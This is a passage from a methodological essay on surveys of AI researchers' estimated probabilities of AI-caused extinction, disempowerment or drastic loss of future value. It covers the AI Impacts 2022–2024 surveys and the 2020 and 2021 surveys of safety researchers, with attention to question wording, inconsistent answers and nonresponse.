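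That pattern would also appear if the phrase stirred the imagination mainly of people already worried, so the spread doesn't show which explanation is right. The assumption of lost control seems the more likely main cause, because it would directly produce higher answers than the general version, without anyone reasoning badly. It is also easy to test, since AI Impacts already develops its questions by having people take the survey and talk aloud about what they think each one means. A dozen such interviews would probably show whether people read the clause as a condition. Splitting the question into two steps, one about losing control and one about what follows, would remove the ambiguity.

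Until somebody does this, the versions can't be used to find out how much of the danger researchers attribute to losing control of AI and how much to misuse, war and accidents, which is what readers would most like to learn from them. Subtracting the loss-of-control mean from the general mean should give the risk from everything else, but for 2023 the result is negative (−3.2 percentage points).

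The wording effects here are fairly small. In 2023, the mean answers to any two versions differed by at most 5 percentage points. By comparison, the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* answered a lightly altered form of the general version and gave a mean of 50.5%, 34 points above the mean for researchers who saw the original.

### The 2024 wave

AI Impacts collected the next answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the median for the general version had doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean had risen by only two percentage points, to 18.3%. The doubling isn't very surprising, because forty more answers of 10% would have raised the 2023 median to 10%.

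Pooling the three versions gives a less noisy comparison between the years. In 2024 the 1,489 answers had a mean of 18.2%, and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Weighting the three 2023 versions by their number of answers gives a mean of 16.6%, with about 47% of respondents giving at least 10%. The mean therefore rose by about 1.5 percentage points and the share giving at least 10% by about four. The rise is a little too large to attribute comfortably to chance, provided that AI Impacts divided respondents among the versions in roughly the same proportions in both years. Some of it may reflect a change in who replied, since the response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

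Portfolio also reports that 26% of the 2024 respondents gave at least 25%. Their answers account for at least 6.5 points of the 18.2-point mean. Because about half of the researchers gave less than 10% and a quarter gave 25% or more, the 18% average describes very few researchers' actual opinions.

The general version's mean is almost identical to the mean for all three versions together, so the other two must also have averaged about 18% between them. The same reversal as before is possible, with the loss-of-control answers above 18% and the 100-year answers below.

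### Whether the question invites alarm

When the 2023 results came out in January 2024, headlines said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. They left out disempowerment and presented the median answer of a very divided group as the view of the whole profession. Scientific American reported complaints from some of the researchers AI Impacts had invited, who thought the questions were also a problem.

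Besides objecting to the assumption of HLMI, Dietterich argued that asking people for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat, and that the survey focused on how much to worry instead of carefully analysing particular risks. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who regretted taking part, objected that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had not invited authors from the leading conferences on AI and ethics, and guessed that the people who answer such emails tend to be junior or keen to have a say. Others noted that AI Impacts has taken funds from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of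 the main threats to humanity's survival.

The survey's own results complicate Van Erven's complaint, because the loss-of-control version comes closest to specifying a mechanism and got the highest answers. Naming a mechanism may well make a question better, but it won't necessarily lower the answers.

Grace told the magazine that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that there should be "at least one survey" about it. She replied more fully in the AI Impacts FAQ, mostly to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take part. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", but it also named the team and linked to earlier surveys, so some recipients could have guessed what it would ask about. In 2022, however, Grace had sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence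 Research Institute, and response rates were similar.

In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. Grace works out the worst case, in which the missing 5% were the least worried people and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the extinction-or-disempowerment question. The true median would then be at the 45th percentile of the published answers, which is still 5%. This argument is much weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished. If the missing 27% had all been the least worried, the true median would be near the 31st percentile of the answers, which could well be under 5%, though nobody has reason to think the 2022 dropouts were so uniform.

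Another 492 people, about 15% of those who opened the 2023 survey, left without answering anything. Grace replies that they could see only the first three pages before they had to answer something, and that only the third mentioned extinction. She also notes that researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond and gave higher probabilities when they did, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimates slightly.

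She answers the charge that the survey is steeped in doom by pointing out that half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. This is true, although the list they rated also includes the two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals. AI Impacts can use this split to test Dietterich's claim. If mentioning one danger affects answers about another, people who had just rated deepfakes and rigged hiring systems should give different probabilities of extinction from people who had not.

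Extinction ranks lower among researchers' concerns when surveys word their questions differently. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 wave, 83% said AI that spreads false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% and 43% for the scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals. It also cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. These results don't contradict the probabilities, because a researcher can put 10% on catastrophe and still worry most about something she thinks is already happening. But a reader who sees only the answers to the extinction-or-disempowerment questions will overestimate how much attention researchers give the subject.

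Grace's strongest evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the 5% median comes from people who had barely thought about the subject. Respondents rated how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who chose "very little" or "a little", the median across the extinction-or-disempowerment questions was 5%, the same as for everyone. Among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" it was 9%. (A table in the appendix to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests a much wider gulf on the five-outcome question, with 71% of the more thoughtful group giving "extremely bad" more than 10%. The next table puts that group's median at 5%. At least one of the two must be wrong.)

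The median among respondents who had thought little about the issue is convincing evidence against the claim that people already worried about extinction dominated the sample. It is a much weaker answer to Dietterich's objection that the question itself influences the people reading it. Someone who can't remember ever considering human extinction has no settled probability to report. They may see that a research team thinks the possibility worth asking about, conclude that it can't be absurd, and enter a small round number.

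## The same researchers asked in both ways

In 2023 almost everyone who took the AI Impacts survey answered both kinds of question. The five-outcome question came by the third page, and respondents had to answer it to continue. One of the three extinction-or-disempowerment questions came at the end. Of the 2,778 respondents, 2,704 answered the first and 2,637 the second, so at least 2,563 answered both. This is the cleanest comparison available between two descriptions of the disaster, because a gap between the answers can't come from different people replying or from AI improving between surveys.

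The 2022 results are less directly comparable. That year, 559 people answered the five-outcome question but only 311 answered an extinction-or-disempowerment question, so the average for "extremely bad" includes at least 248 people who did not answer the other question. In both years, the two questions also differed in answer format and position in the questionnaire.

| Year | Version | Mean for this version | Mean for "extremely bad" | Gap in points |
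|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | General | 15.7% | 14% | 1.7 |
| 2022 | Loss-of-control | 20.5% | 14% | 6.5 |
| 2023 | General | 16.2% | 9% | 7.2 |
| 2023 | Loss-of-control | 19.4% | 9% | 10.4 |
| 2023 | 100-year | 14.4% | 9% | 5.4 |

AI Impacts rounds the "extremely bad" means to whole numbers, so each gap could be off by about half a point.

In 2023 the median answer was 5% for both the general version and "extremely bad". The share of respondents who answered 10% or more was 47% for the general version and 38% for "extremely bad". The medians show no effect from the wording, but the means suggest that it nearly doubled the estimated risk.

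Between 2022 and 2023, the gap between answers to the two kinds of question grew from about 4 points to about 9, averaged over the two versions used in both years. This was almost entirely because the mean for "extremely bad" fell. Sampling error doesn't easily explain a change that large, even with the small groups of 2022. So there is no fixed conversion between the two questions. Adding seven points to an "extremely bad" figure would give roughly the right answer for the general version in 2023 and a figure five points too high in 2022.

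### Why the gap should run the other way

"Extremely bad" has extinction as its example and leaves room for other horrors, so it looks at least as broad as "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It should have got the higher answers. The complication is that the five-outcome question assumes HLMI, and the other questions do not. For a respondent who regards every case of extinction or permanent disempowerment as extremely bad, the most the assumption can do is this:

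P(extinction or disempowerment) ≤ P(extremely bad, given HLMI) + P(extinction or disempowerment, and HLMI never exists).

With the 2023 means, 16.2% can be at most 9% plus the last term, so the last term must average at least 7.2%. The respondents would have to put nearly half of the whole danger in futures where AI ruins humanity and HLMI never arrives. It is hard to believe that they saw so much danger there on average, since they gave HLMI an even chance of being feasible by 2047. The view would still be coherent, because someone could expect engineered plagues, designed with the help of fairly limited AI systems, to wipe out humanity before machines can do every job.

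The result for the 100-year version is a little more puzzling. That version excludes any catastrophe after 100 years, yet its mean was still five points higher than the mean for "extremely bad", which has no deadline.

### How many people reversed the order

Comparing each person's two answers would show how often the narrower outcome got the higher probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports results for groups and doesn't include this comparison. The best-known reanalysis of the 2023 data doesn't include it either. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a short post by Ben Weinstein-Raun from December 2024, only announces a report by Tom Adamczewski and his open-source code. Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, covers only when AI will reach various milestones, and he says he ignores the questions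 about whether its impact will be good or bad.

The group figures do give a minimum for how many researchers wrongly gave extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than the broader "extremely bad" outcome. Because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, about 38% of the people who got the general version should have given "extremely bad" at least 10% on the five-outcome question, much like everyone else. Of all the people who got that version, 47% gave at least 10% to extinction or disempowerment. Even if all of the 38% are also among the 47%, the other 9 in every 100 gave 10% or more to extinction or disempowerment but less than 10% to "extremely bad". The same subtraction gives a minimum of 13 in 100 for the loss-of-control version and 3 in 100 for the 100-year version. Across all three versions, the minimum is about 230 researchers.

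A higher threshold reveals more respondents who reversed the order. The middle half of the loss-of-control answers spans 29 points, so at least a quarter of that group answered 29% or more. No more than about one respondent in ten gave "extremely bad" over 25%. At least 15 in 100 of the loss-of-control group must therefore have given loss of control a higher probability than "extremely bad". Sampling error could shift these figures by two or three points, but they are still minimums. The true counts are probably a good deal higher, because neither threshold would detect someone who answered 1% for "extremely bad" and 4% for loss of control.

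Some reversals are careless errors. A person unsure whether to answer 5% or 10% may give one number early in the survey and the other 15 minutes later. But this should raise second answers as often as it lowers them, so it can't explain a gap that runs in one direction.

### Possible causes

Tversky and Koehler's theory of probability judgement predicts that researchers will give disaster a lower probability when it is one of five outcomes sharing 100% than when they are asked about it alone. The theory treats a probability as the support for one description divided by the total support for all of them. Suppose a researcher's support for disaster has a strength of 1 and her support for "anything else" has a strength of 9. Asked about disaster alone, she answers 10%. The five-outcome question replaces "anything else" with four separate futures, each of which brings possibilities to mind. If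 their combined support has a strength of 19, her answer for disaster falls to 5%.

The format also affects the answers of respondents who have no idea. Asked for one probability, they may well type 50%. With five boxes, the equivalent answer is 20% in each. If one respondent in ten answered this way, that would produce 3 points of the 7-point gap.

The survey's questions about timing show that the form of an answer can have effects this large. AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely HLMI was within a given number of years, and asked others how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability. In Adamczewski's tables, the median respondent in the first group gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years. In the second group, the median answer for a 50% chance was also 20 years. The form of the question moved the probability of HLMI within 20 years by about 20 points.

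But the boxes were the same in 2022, when the mean for "extremely bad" was 14%. The format may well cause a gap of a few points every year, but it doesn't explain why the gap grew.

By the last question, respondents had spent a quarter of an hour thinking about machines that outperform humans, and some had also read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". That could have raised their later answers. But people also like to be consistent, so someone who remembered answering 5% earlier might have given the same answer again, which would shrink the gap between their answers.

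Question order could also have lowered the earlier answers in 2023, when about half of the respondents first rated the new list of worrying scenarios. After considering deepfakes, biased hiring systems and mass unemployment, respondents might have assigned more probability to "on balance bad" and less to "extremely bad". The median for "on balance bad" did rise that year. If the list had this effect, the half who saw it first should have given lower numbers for "extremely bad" than the other half. The published group results don't include this comparison.

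Respondents may have read "similarly permanent and severe" loosely and counted milder kinds of disempowerment. Suppose a researcher gives 3% to extinction, 4% to brutal rule by machines, and 9% to a future where people live pleasantly but AI systems decide everything that matters. He could answer 7% for "extremely bad", put the pleasant future under "on balance bad", and then answer 16% to the last question because people in that future have permanently lost their power.

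The numbers are consistent with this. The mean for "on balance bad" was 18% in 2023. If about two-fifths of that went to futures like the pleasant one, they would account for the whole gap between 9% and 16.2%. The loss-of-control mean of 19.4% is also well below the 27% that respondents gave to the two bad outcomes together.

The concern ratings provide some independent support. When AI Impacts ranks the eleven scenarios by extreme concern, the one in which powerful AI systems with the wrong goals reduce the role of humans in decisions comes tenth, below people spending less time with each other because they are talking to AI. Respondents may also have rated it low because they thought it unlikely, and its wording does not make the loss permanent. Still, many AI researchers apparently don't take a description of humans losing influence over decisions to mean the end of the world.

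This explanation also fits the change between the years, because people whose fears hadn't changed could have moved some disempowerment futures from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad" in 2023. It is therefore the best supported of the four explanations, though it depends partly on the first, since people could not have moved these futures if the question had offered only one category.

The medians match but the means differ, so the gap must come mostly from the high answers. It would take more than a few of them. To produce the whole gap, about 18 in every 100 people would have to answer 50% instead of 10%. Even if the changes were all from 0% to 100%, it would take about 95 of the 1,321 people who saw the general version, which is too many to be stray typing errors.

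The mean is also insensitive to changes in sceptics' answers. Adamczewski illustrates this with two forecasters. If one says 10% and the other 1%, the mean is 5.5%, and if the second cuts her estimate to 0.1%, the mean is still 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second, which reflects her change of mind much better. But it doesn't work for a survey like this, because a single answer of exactly 0% makes the average zero. The 7-point gap therefore mainly reflects how the worried respondents' answers differed between the two questions, and a sceptic who multiplied his answer by ten would hardly affect it.

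The individual answers could help distinguish most of these causes. If adding "on balance bad" to "extremely bad" removes most of the reversals, respondents probably had milder disempowerment in mind. A cluster of people who typed about 20% earlier and 50% at the end would suggest that the format caused the reversals.

### What people meant by "extremely bad"

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* calls the two kinds of answer close, and suggests this might mean that "the bulk of the extremely bad outcomes imagined" involved extinction or similar disempowerment rather than other bad outcomes.

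The inference works for one perfectly consistent person. If "extremely bad" includes everything in the narrower description, and she gives both the same probability, she leaves no probability for other extremely bad futures. (This ignores the assumption about HLMI, which makes little difference to somebody who is sure HLMI will come.) But 9 in 100 respondents broke the containment rule by giving the narrower outcome a higher probability than the broader one, so we can't tell from a match between the group's two medians which futures either one covers.

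The medians match for the whole sample on two of the three versions, but they differ within some groups. Among respondents who had studied in Asia, the median was 5% for "extremely bad" and 10% across the extinction-or-disempowerment questions. Among those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines, the medians were 5% and 9%, if the paper's table is right. So the gap is not limited to people who were guessing about a subject they had never considered.

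Grace is more cautious in the AI Impacts FAQ, which she published in October 2025, the same month as the journal paper. One serious limitation she lists is that nobody knows which extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind, and she says there is some evidence that literal extinction accounts for a low share of them. Some respondents wrote about other risks in their comments, and in her experience AI researchers often seem more worried about things other than extinction. She adds that simplifying the results to "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead, perhaps more than one would expect, if "extinction" brings different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does.

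These two positions are closer than they first appear, because the paper's suggestion covers extinction and disempowerment together, while Grace's doubt is about extinction alone. Both would be right if most respondents were imagining people who survive without any power. One of her footnotes gives some support to this, saying that a number of the comments described outcomes in the "similarly bad or disempowering" category. But she also allows for "other extremely bad scenarios", while the paper's suggestion leaves very little room for them. They might differ, for example, on a permanent human dictatorship.

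The comments are weak evidence for either view. AI Impacts asks only a random subset of respondents the open questions, so the comments don't come only from people with an agenda. But Grace describes having read some of them and gives no count. Comments are also likely to mention extinction less often than respondents think of it. The question already gives extinction as its example, so a respondent thinking of a dictatorship has more reason to write a comment than one thinking of extinction.

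The paired answers do support the more modest claim that most of these researchers saw a real chance of something terrible. The median answer to every question was 5% or higher. Grace relies on this agreement when she calls the finding robust, and she is right to do so for a claim this vague.

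## "Drastically less than it could have been": the 2021 survey of safety researchers

AI Impacts leaves each respondent to decide whether a future that has lost value is bad enough to count. Rob Bensinger asked about lost value directly in a survey he published as *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). In May 2021 he sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 (38%) replied.

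The survey came out of an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Bensinger had criticised an analysis that gave a low probability to one class of AI disaster. He repeated his 2017 prediction that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five organisations would put the chance of unsolved technical problems causing "a permanent and drastic reduction in the amount of value in our future" above 10%. Another reader doubted this and offered to bet on it.

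Bensinger wrote directly to the research team at his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and the foundation Open Philanthropy to pass the survey to colleagues who researched long-term AI topics. The figure of 117 is approximate. The contact at OpenAI, for example, posted the survey in an 85-person chat channel, asked only those who fitted the description to reply, and guessed how many that was. No respondent named DeepMind as an employer.

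Respondents could type any probability and add comments. Bensinger removed the names and published every answer in a spreadsheet, so anyone can recalculate his averages or find respondents who read a phrase in an unusual way.

### The two questions

Both questions open with "How likely do you think it is that the overall value of the future", go on with "will be drastically less than it could have been, as a result of", and then name different causes:

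- The safety-research question: "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research".
- The intentions question: "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

Neither has an end date, and neither mentions extinction. (The two names are only for convenience here. Bensinger numbered them.)

Of the three notes that came with the questions, one defined technical AI safety research as good-quality technical work on getting highly capable AI systems to produce reliably beneficial long-term outcomes. Another explained that "could have been" in the safety-research question meant comparing our future with that of an otherwise similar world that had made a huge effort on AI safety. Bensinger suggested imagining that software copies of human brains let ten thousand well-coordinated top researchers work together for 200 years of their own time, well before anyone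 built artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that this changed nothing else about the world. He did not want respondents to compare our future with one in which God hands humanity "the Optimal, Inhumanly Perfect Program".

The last note explained why he asked both questions. Somebody who thought AI systems might act against their makers' intentions even after that enormous research effort would give a lower answer to the safety-research question than to the intentions question.

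The reverse is also possible, because some disasters that better research could prevent don't involve AI systems defying anybody. Neither event contains the other, so the containment rule doesn't say which answer should be higher. Futures that count under both questions cancel out when one answer is subtracted from the other:

P(intentions) − P(safety research) = P(only the intentions question applies) − P(only the safety-research question applies).

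One respondent answered 20% and then 90%, which implies at least a 70% chance of disasters in which AI systems go against their deployers' wishes and more technical research would not have helped enough. This person explained that humanity needs a major effort on a much wider "basket of things" than technical research.

### The test futures under both questions

In Future A everybody dies, which nearly all respondents would call a drastic loss of value. The cause is harder to classify. Extinction caused by a terrorist using an obedient AI system doesn't count under the intentions question, but it could count under the safety-research question if better research would have produced systems that refuse such requests.

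Future B, in which AI systems permanently decide what happens to people, counts only if it makes the future much less valuable than it could have been. A respondent who expects AI systems to rule wisely can leave it out without considering whether a benign loss of power is "severe".

Future C, the value-eroded future, can count under Bensinger's wording even though nobody has died or lost any power, so these questions fit it better than any AI Impacts asked. The causal clause still makes it unclear whether Future C counts, because each of the competing AI systems might be doing exactly what its owner asked. A literal reader would then leave Future C out of the intentions question, while someone who reasons that no owner wanted the combined result would include it.

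The intentions question excludes Future D, the permanent dictatorship, because its rulers deployed the AI systems and got what they intended. The safety-research question may include it. One respondent answered 10% to the safety-research question and 5% to the intentions question. This person thought a "really truly massive research effort" might also fix failures of human coordination, and mentioned nuclear war, climate change and resistance to authoritarianism, so the dictatorship counted only toward their safety-research answer.

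Whether the safety-research question covers future E, a good future that falls well short of the best, depends on how the respondent reads "drastically" and what they compare E with. If ten thousand researchers working for two centuries could have made the future many times better, E counts, even though everyone in it is better off than people are today.

### The answers

The median answer was 20% for the safety-research question and 30% for the intentions question, and the means were about 30% and 40%. These figures leave out one respondent who gave ranges of 10–50% and 10–90%. The spreadsheet also shows how answers differ between people who had done a lot of technical safety research and those who had done a lot of AI governance or strategy research.

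| Respondents | Number | Safety-research question: median | Mean | Intentions question: median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who gave single numbers | 43 | 20% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Technical researchers only | 26 | 22.5% | 34% | 35% | 42% |
| Governance and strategy researchers only | 10 | 12% | 19% | 16.5% | 32% |

The other seven ticked both boxes or neither.

Respondents disagreed widely. Answers to the intentions question ranged from 2% to 98%, with the middle half between 15% and 63%. The mean was 40%, but only three of the 43 answers were between 31% and 49%. Answers to the safety-research question were nearly as spread out, ranging from 1.9% to 98%.

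Technical researchers gave higher answers than governance and strategy researchers, but one group had only ten people, so the gap could be due to chance. Nine of the ten answered 20% or less to the safety-research question, and the tenth answered 80%. Without that person, the group's mean would be 12%. On the intentions question, six answered 18% or less, three answered 50% and one answered 95%, which looks more like disagreement than a shared opinion.

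Most people (29 of 43) gave a higher answer to the intentions question, as Bensinger's note anticipated. Nine gave the same answer to both, and five gave a higher answer to the safety-research question. Two of the five explained their answers by citing dangers that the intentions question doesn't cover, such as AI problems other than misalignment that also have technical solutions. A third counted cases in which some people do enough safety research but others fail to apply it.

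Bensinger also checked his 2017 prediction. Of the 19 technical or strategy researchers who named one of the five organisations he had in mind, 11 (58%) answered the safety-research question with a probability above 10%. He called this "a far cry" from the 80% he had predicted, attributed part of the difference to changes in the field since 2017, and said the result cast some doubt on his original claim.

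He was perhaps too hard on himself. Five more of the 19 answered exactly 10%, so 16 of the 19 (84%) gave *at least* 10%. The safety-research question is also narrower than his prediction, since it leaves out technical problems that even the enormous effort would fail to solve. On the intentions question, 15 of the 19 (79%) gave more than 10%. The prediction as he worded it still failed, but that result depends heavily on five people answering exactly 10% and on which of the two questions is used to test it.

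### How respondents read the words

Several respondents said in their comments how they would have answered if they had read a question differently. This is rare and useful evidence about wording, because the two answers come from the same person on the same day, with the same beliefs.

| Question | Answer given | The other reading | Answer under that reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions | 50% | Leave out futures that fall short only because nobody builds AI that is capable enough | About 15% |
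| Intentions | 56% | Take "what the people deploying them wanted" literally, even where their wishes are bad for the future | About 38% |
| Intentions | 96% | Leave out disasters whose deployers didn't care what happened | About 85% |
| Safety research | 15% | The researchers build the first AGI themselves, instead of leaving a blueprint that others may ignore | About 30% |

The shifts range from 11 to 35 percentage points. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean answers to the three extinction-or-disempowerment questions differed by at most 5 points. People have more reason to mention another reading when it would change their answer a lot, so these four can't be typical. If the three who commented on the intentions question had all switched, the group's mean would have fallen from 40% to 39% and the median would have stayed at 30%. Nobody knows how many of the others had equally personal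 readings without mentioning them. Bensinger noticed that people with high probabilities left more comments, so the optimists' readings are harder to recover.

The respondent who gave the 50% in the top row reasoned that humanity may need very capable AI to get anywhere near the best possible future. A world that never builds such AI would then be worth drastically less than it could have been, and in a thin sense AI systems would not have done what people wanted, because they would not have been able to. That is a valid reading of the words, and under it the question covers futures that lack very capable AI as well as those where AI is dangerous. Another respondent, who answered 1.9% and 2%, added that these low answers did not come from doubting AGI, which this person thought about 94% likely.

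The respondent who answered 15% and 50% was counting a stranger kind of loss. Human preferences might be so inconsistent, and so dependent on how people arrive at them, that "there was never any robust win available". AI could then only shape what people want into something arbitrary and satisfy that, leaving a world they would have disliked if they had reflected slightly differently. The respondent wondered whether this was "quite a central example" of a drastic loss of value, but counted it. This is the clearest case in any of these surveys of a researcher giving a high probability to a value-eroded future. Nobody in that future dies or complains, so a question about extinction or disempowerment would probably have missed it.

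One respondent who answered 50% to both questions had a milder version in mind. This person's list of dangers included a happiness drug that everybody ends up taking, which might leave humanity content "by living as monks".

The phrase "wanted/intended" was also ambiguous. A respondent who gave 80% and 70% said it mattered a lot whether the phrase meant people's current values or the values they would hold after some process of reflection. If an AI system earned a company exactly the profits it asked for, but ruined something the company's owners would have valued on reflection, it would have done what they intended in the first sense but not in the second.

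Another respondent, who answered 60% and 80%, asked what world the intentions question compares our future with. It could be one in which AI systems somehow do what their deployers want, or one in which humanity makes a serious effort to solve the problem. Bensinger's note about ten thousand researchers clarified the comparison only for the safety-research question.

People disagreed even about that note. One respondent thought a civilisation willing to hold back and do two centuries of research first would already have removed most of the danger, so the two answers should be close. A reader who was predicting the results raised their own answer to the safety-research question from 2.5% to 4% after reading the note, then objected that ten thousand researchers working for 200 years would soon turn to moral philosophy and political science, because the largest remaining problems would no longer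 be technical.

A LessWrong reader thought a few of the numbers "really high" and asked whether those respondents had answered a different question, giving the probability of disaster on the assumption that safety research falls short or that AI systems are misaligned. The same misreading may have inflated the loss-of-control answers in the AI Impacts survey. Another reader replied that they knew at least one person in the field who did hold probabilities that high for the questions as written. Respondents' comments support this reply, since several people who gave high answers explained which outcomes they were adding up, and none described assuming such a failure. But the respondents who answered 92% to both questions, or 80% and 95%, left no comment.

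### How much is "drastically"?

One reader of the results went over the wording several times and still couldn't tell whether "drastically less" meant losing a large share of the future's value or a large amount of it. These readings can give different answers because the future could be so big. Suppose the best attainable future contains 10^30 good lives (an invented number), and people achieve 99.9% of it. Hardly anybody would call a 0.1% loss drastic, but it amounts to 10^27 lives, far more than have ever been lived.

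On the absolute reading, almost any imperfection counts as a drastic loss. Bensinger pointed out that each day's delay in settling the universe puts hundreds of thousands of stars permanently out of reach, because distant galaxies are moving away from us. If losses like that were "drastic", the only consistent answer to his questions would be close to 100%.

He replied that he had meant a large relative loss, which was why he wrote "overall value". He had also echoed the language of Bostrom's definition of existential risk and titled the survey "Existential risk from AI", which every respondent could see. Nobody who took the survey or read a draft had raised the problem, though he granted that someone could misread the phrase without realizing it. The answers to the intentions question partly support him, since half were 30% or lower and someone who counted the loss in absolute terms would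 be very unlikely to answer 2%.

Another commenter worried that questions about falling short of humanity's "maximum potential" invite very high answers, because people are unlikely to arrange the future perfectly and small differences at the start may have huge effects later. Bensinger said he had deliberately avoided that phrase, with help from people who read his drafts. He wrote that losing one galaxy would be enormously important in absolute terms, but that it would be too small a part of what humanity's descendants could reach to count as an existential catastrophe, whereas losing a tenth of all the reachable galaxies would count.

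This rules out the absolute reading but leaves open how large a loss counts as drastic. The reader who had raised the problem answered that some people who care about the long-term future would regard getting 90% of its possible value as basically a win, and that some respondents may have set the bar at a loss of 30% or 50%. A third participant quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes an existential catastrophe as one after which "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Bensinger then looked up Bostrom's later writing and found that Bostrom too wrote of humanity realising only "a small fraction" of what it could have achieved. Bensinger concluded that his own threshold of a tenth was nonstandard, and that leaving it out of the survey was perhaps a good thing because respondents' interpretations would have been closer to Ord's meaning without it.

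The survey's designer had one threshold in mind but ended up hoping that his respondents had used another. The difference matters for anyone who sees a real chance of partial losses. Suppose a respondent gives 10% to futures that lose nearly everything, 4% to futures that lose half, and 12% to futures that lose a tenth. Her answer would be 10% by Ord's standard, 14% if losing half counts, and 26% by Bensinger's standard.

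Bensinger's defence was that the threshold rarely matters. He expected a failure with AGI to destroy 98% or more of the future's value almost every time, in which case thresholds of 50% and 80% give the same answer. That is fair for people who expect AI systems to turn the universe into rubbish. It is less convincing for the respondent with the arbitrary preferences, since reasonable people could put the loss in that future anywhere between nothing and almost everything. It doesn't help with the respondent who answered 20% to both questions and called the wording "confusing". That person thought it could mean either the destruction of the world or a future far better than the present that could have been "drastically better still". The respondent chose 20% as a compromise between the two readings, and would have given a lower number for destruction alone. Bensinger said he would probably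 put a number in the question if he ran the survey again.

Putting a number on "drastically" would not settle what "could have been" means. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks whether to define such a catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value, the probability-weighted average of possible outcomes. Suppose that without an AI failure there is a 1% chance of a future worth 100 and a 99% chance of one worth 1, and that an AI failure guarantees a future worth 1. Humanity then loses 99% of its potential, but expected value falls only from 1.99 to 1, or by about half. There is also a 99% chance that the future is just as good as it would have been without the failure. A researcher who thinks great futures are unlikely could call this failure drastic or nearly harmless, and either answer would fit Bensinger's wording.

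### Who replied

Bensinger urged caution about his numbers because people's views may have affected whether they replied. Respondents who had followed the argument on the forum might also have been influenced by the figures in it, or might have wanted to please a survey author known to think AI risk was high. Working at MIRI, whose staff tend to be pessimistic, might have made a difference too.

He could test only part of this. MIRI staff were about 15% of the people he approached and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, a small difference, but 17 of the 44 respondents didn't name one. The five who named MIRI averaged 80% on the intentions question. Removing them lowers the mean from 40% to 35% and leaves the median at 30%. People who got the survey at the start of May, a week later and two weeks later were about equally likely to reply, so having less time did not make the late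 recipients less likely to respond.

Nonresponse is a bigger problem, since 73 of the 117 people Bensinger approached did not reply. His response rate was 38%, whereas *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021) had a rate of 56% from a similar group nine months earlier. Of his 44 respondents, 40 put at least 10% on the intentions question, counting the person whose range began at 10%. If only half of the nonrespondents would have given at least 10%, the share among everyone he approached would be about 65%. If none of them would have, it would be 34%. Many researchers in this field certainly thought a drastic loss of value through misaligned AI was at least 10% likely, but the median of 30% describes only the 44 respondents and could easily be wrong for the full 117.

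People who knew the field well also failed to predict the results. Bensinger posted the questions a few days before he released the answers, and six readers forecast the median for the safety-research question at 5%, 6%, 10%, 15%, 15% and 64%. The actual median was 20%. Sam Clarke, who had just helped to run the other survey of safety researchers, expected 5% for both questions. The answers alone can't show whether pessimists were more likely to reply or researchers in this small field were more worried than their colleagues had realised.

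Some respondents warned against relying on their numbers. One had spent about three minutes on them. Another, who answered 68% and 63%, said that a few more hours of thought or a change of mood could easily move those answers by tens of percentage points. The respondent who gave ranges felt that "something pathological" was happening in trying to answer at all, and preferred to say that the problem was among the most important in the world.

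Other people leave all of this out when they quote the figure. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, lists the mean from "44 AI safety researchers in 2021" beside individuals' estimates of "p(doom)", a popular shorthand for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Under the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* (2025), a commenter complained that the shorthand can mean AI takeover, human extinction, extinction caused by a takeover, or the loss of all value in the future, and that these probably have quite different probabilities. The post itself reprints both of Bensinger's questions as a more nuanced attempt. His respondents were estimating the probability of losing all the future's value, or of something broader, since "drastically less" doesn't require that all the value be gone.

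## "Existential catastrophe": the same kind of researchers, different words

Nine months before Bensinger sent out his two questions, Sam Clarke and two co-authors asked much the same group of people a similar question. Half of those who answered gave 10% or less, whereas the median answer to Bensinger's intentions question was 30%.

In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues sent a survey to 135 researchers on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Some of the 135 were independent, and the rest worked at organisations including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Montreal institute Mila. The survey was mainly about which kinds of AI disaster they found most likely, and the published summary covers those results. Clarke posted the overall probabilities separately, in a comment under Bensinger's results.

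### What makes a catastrophe "due to AI"

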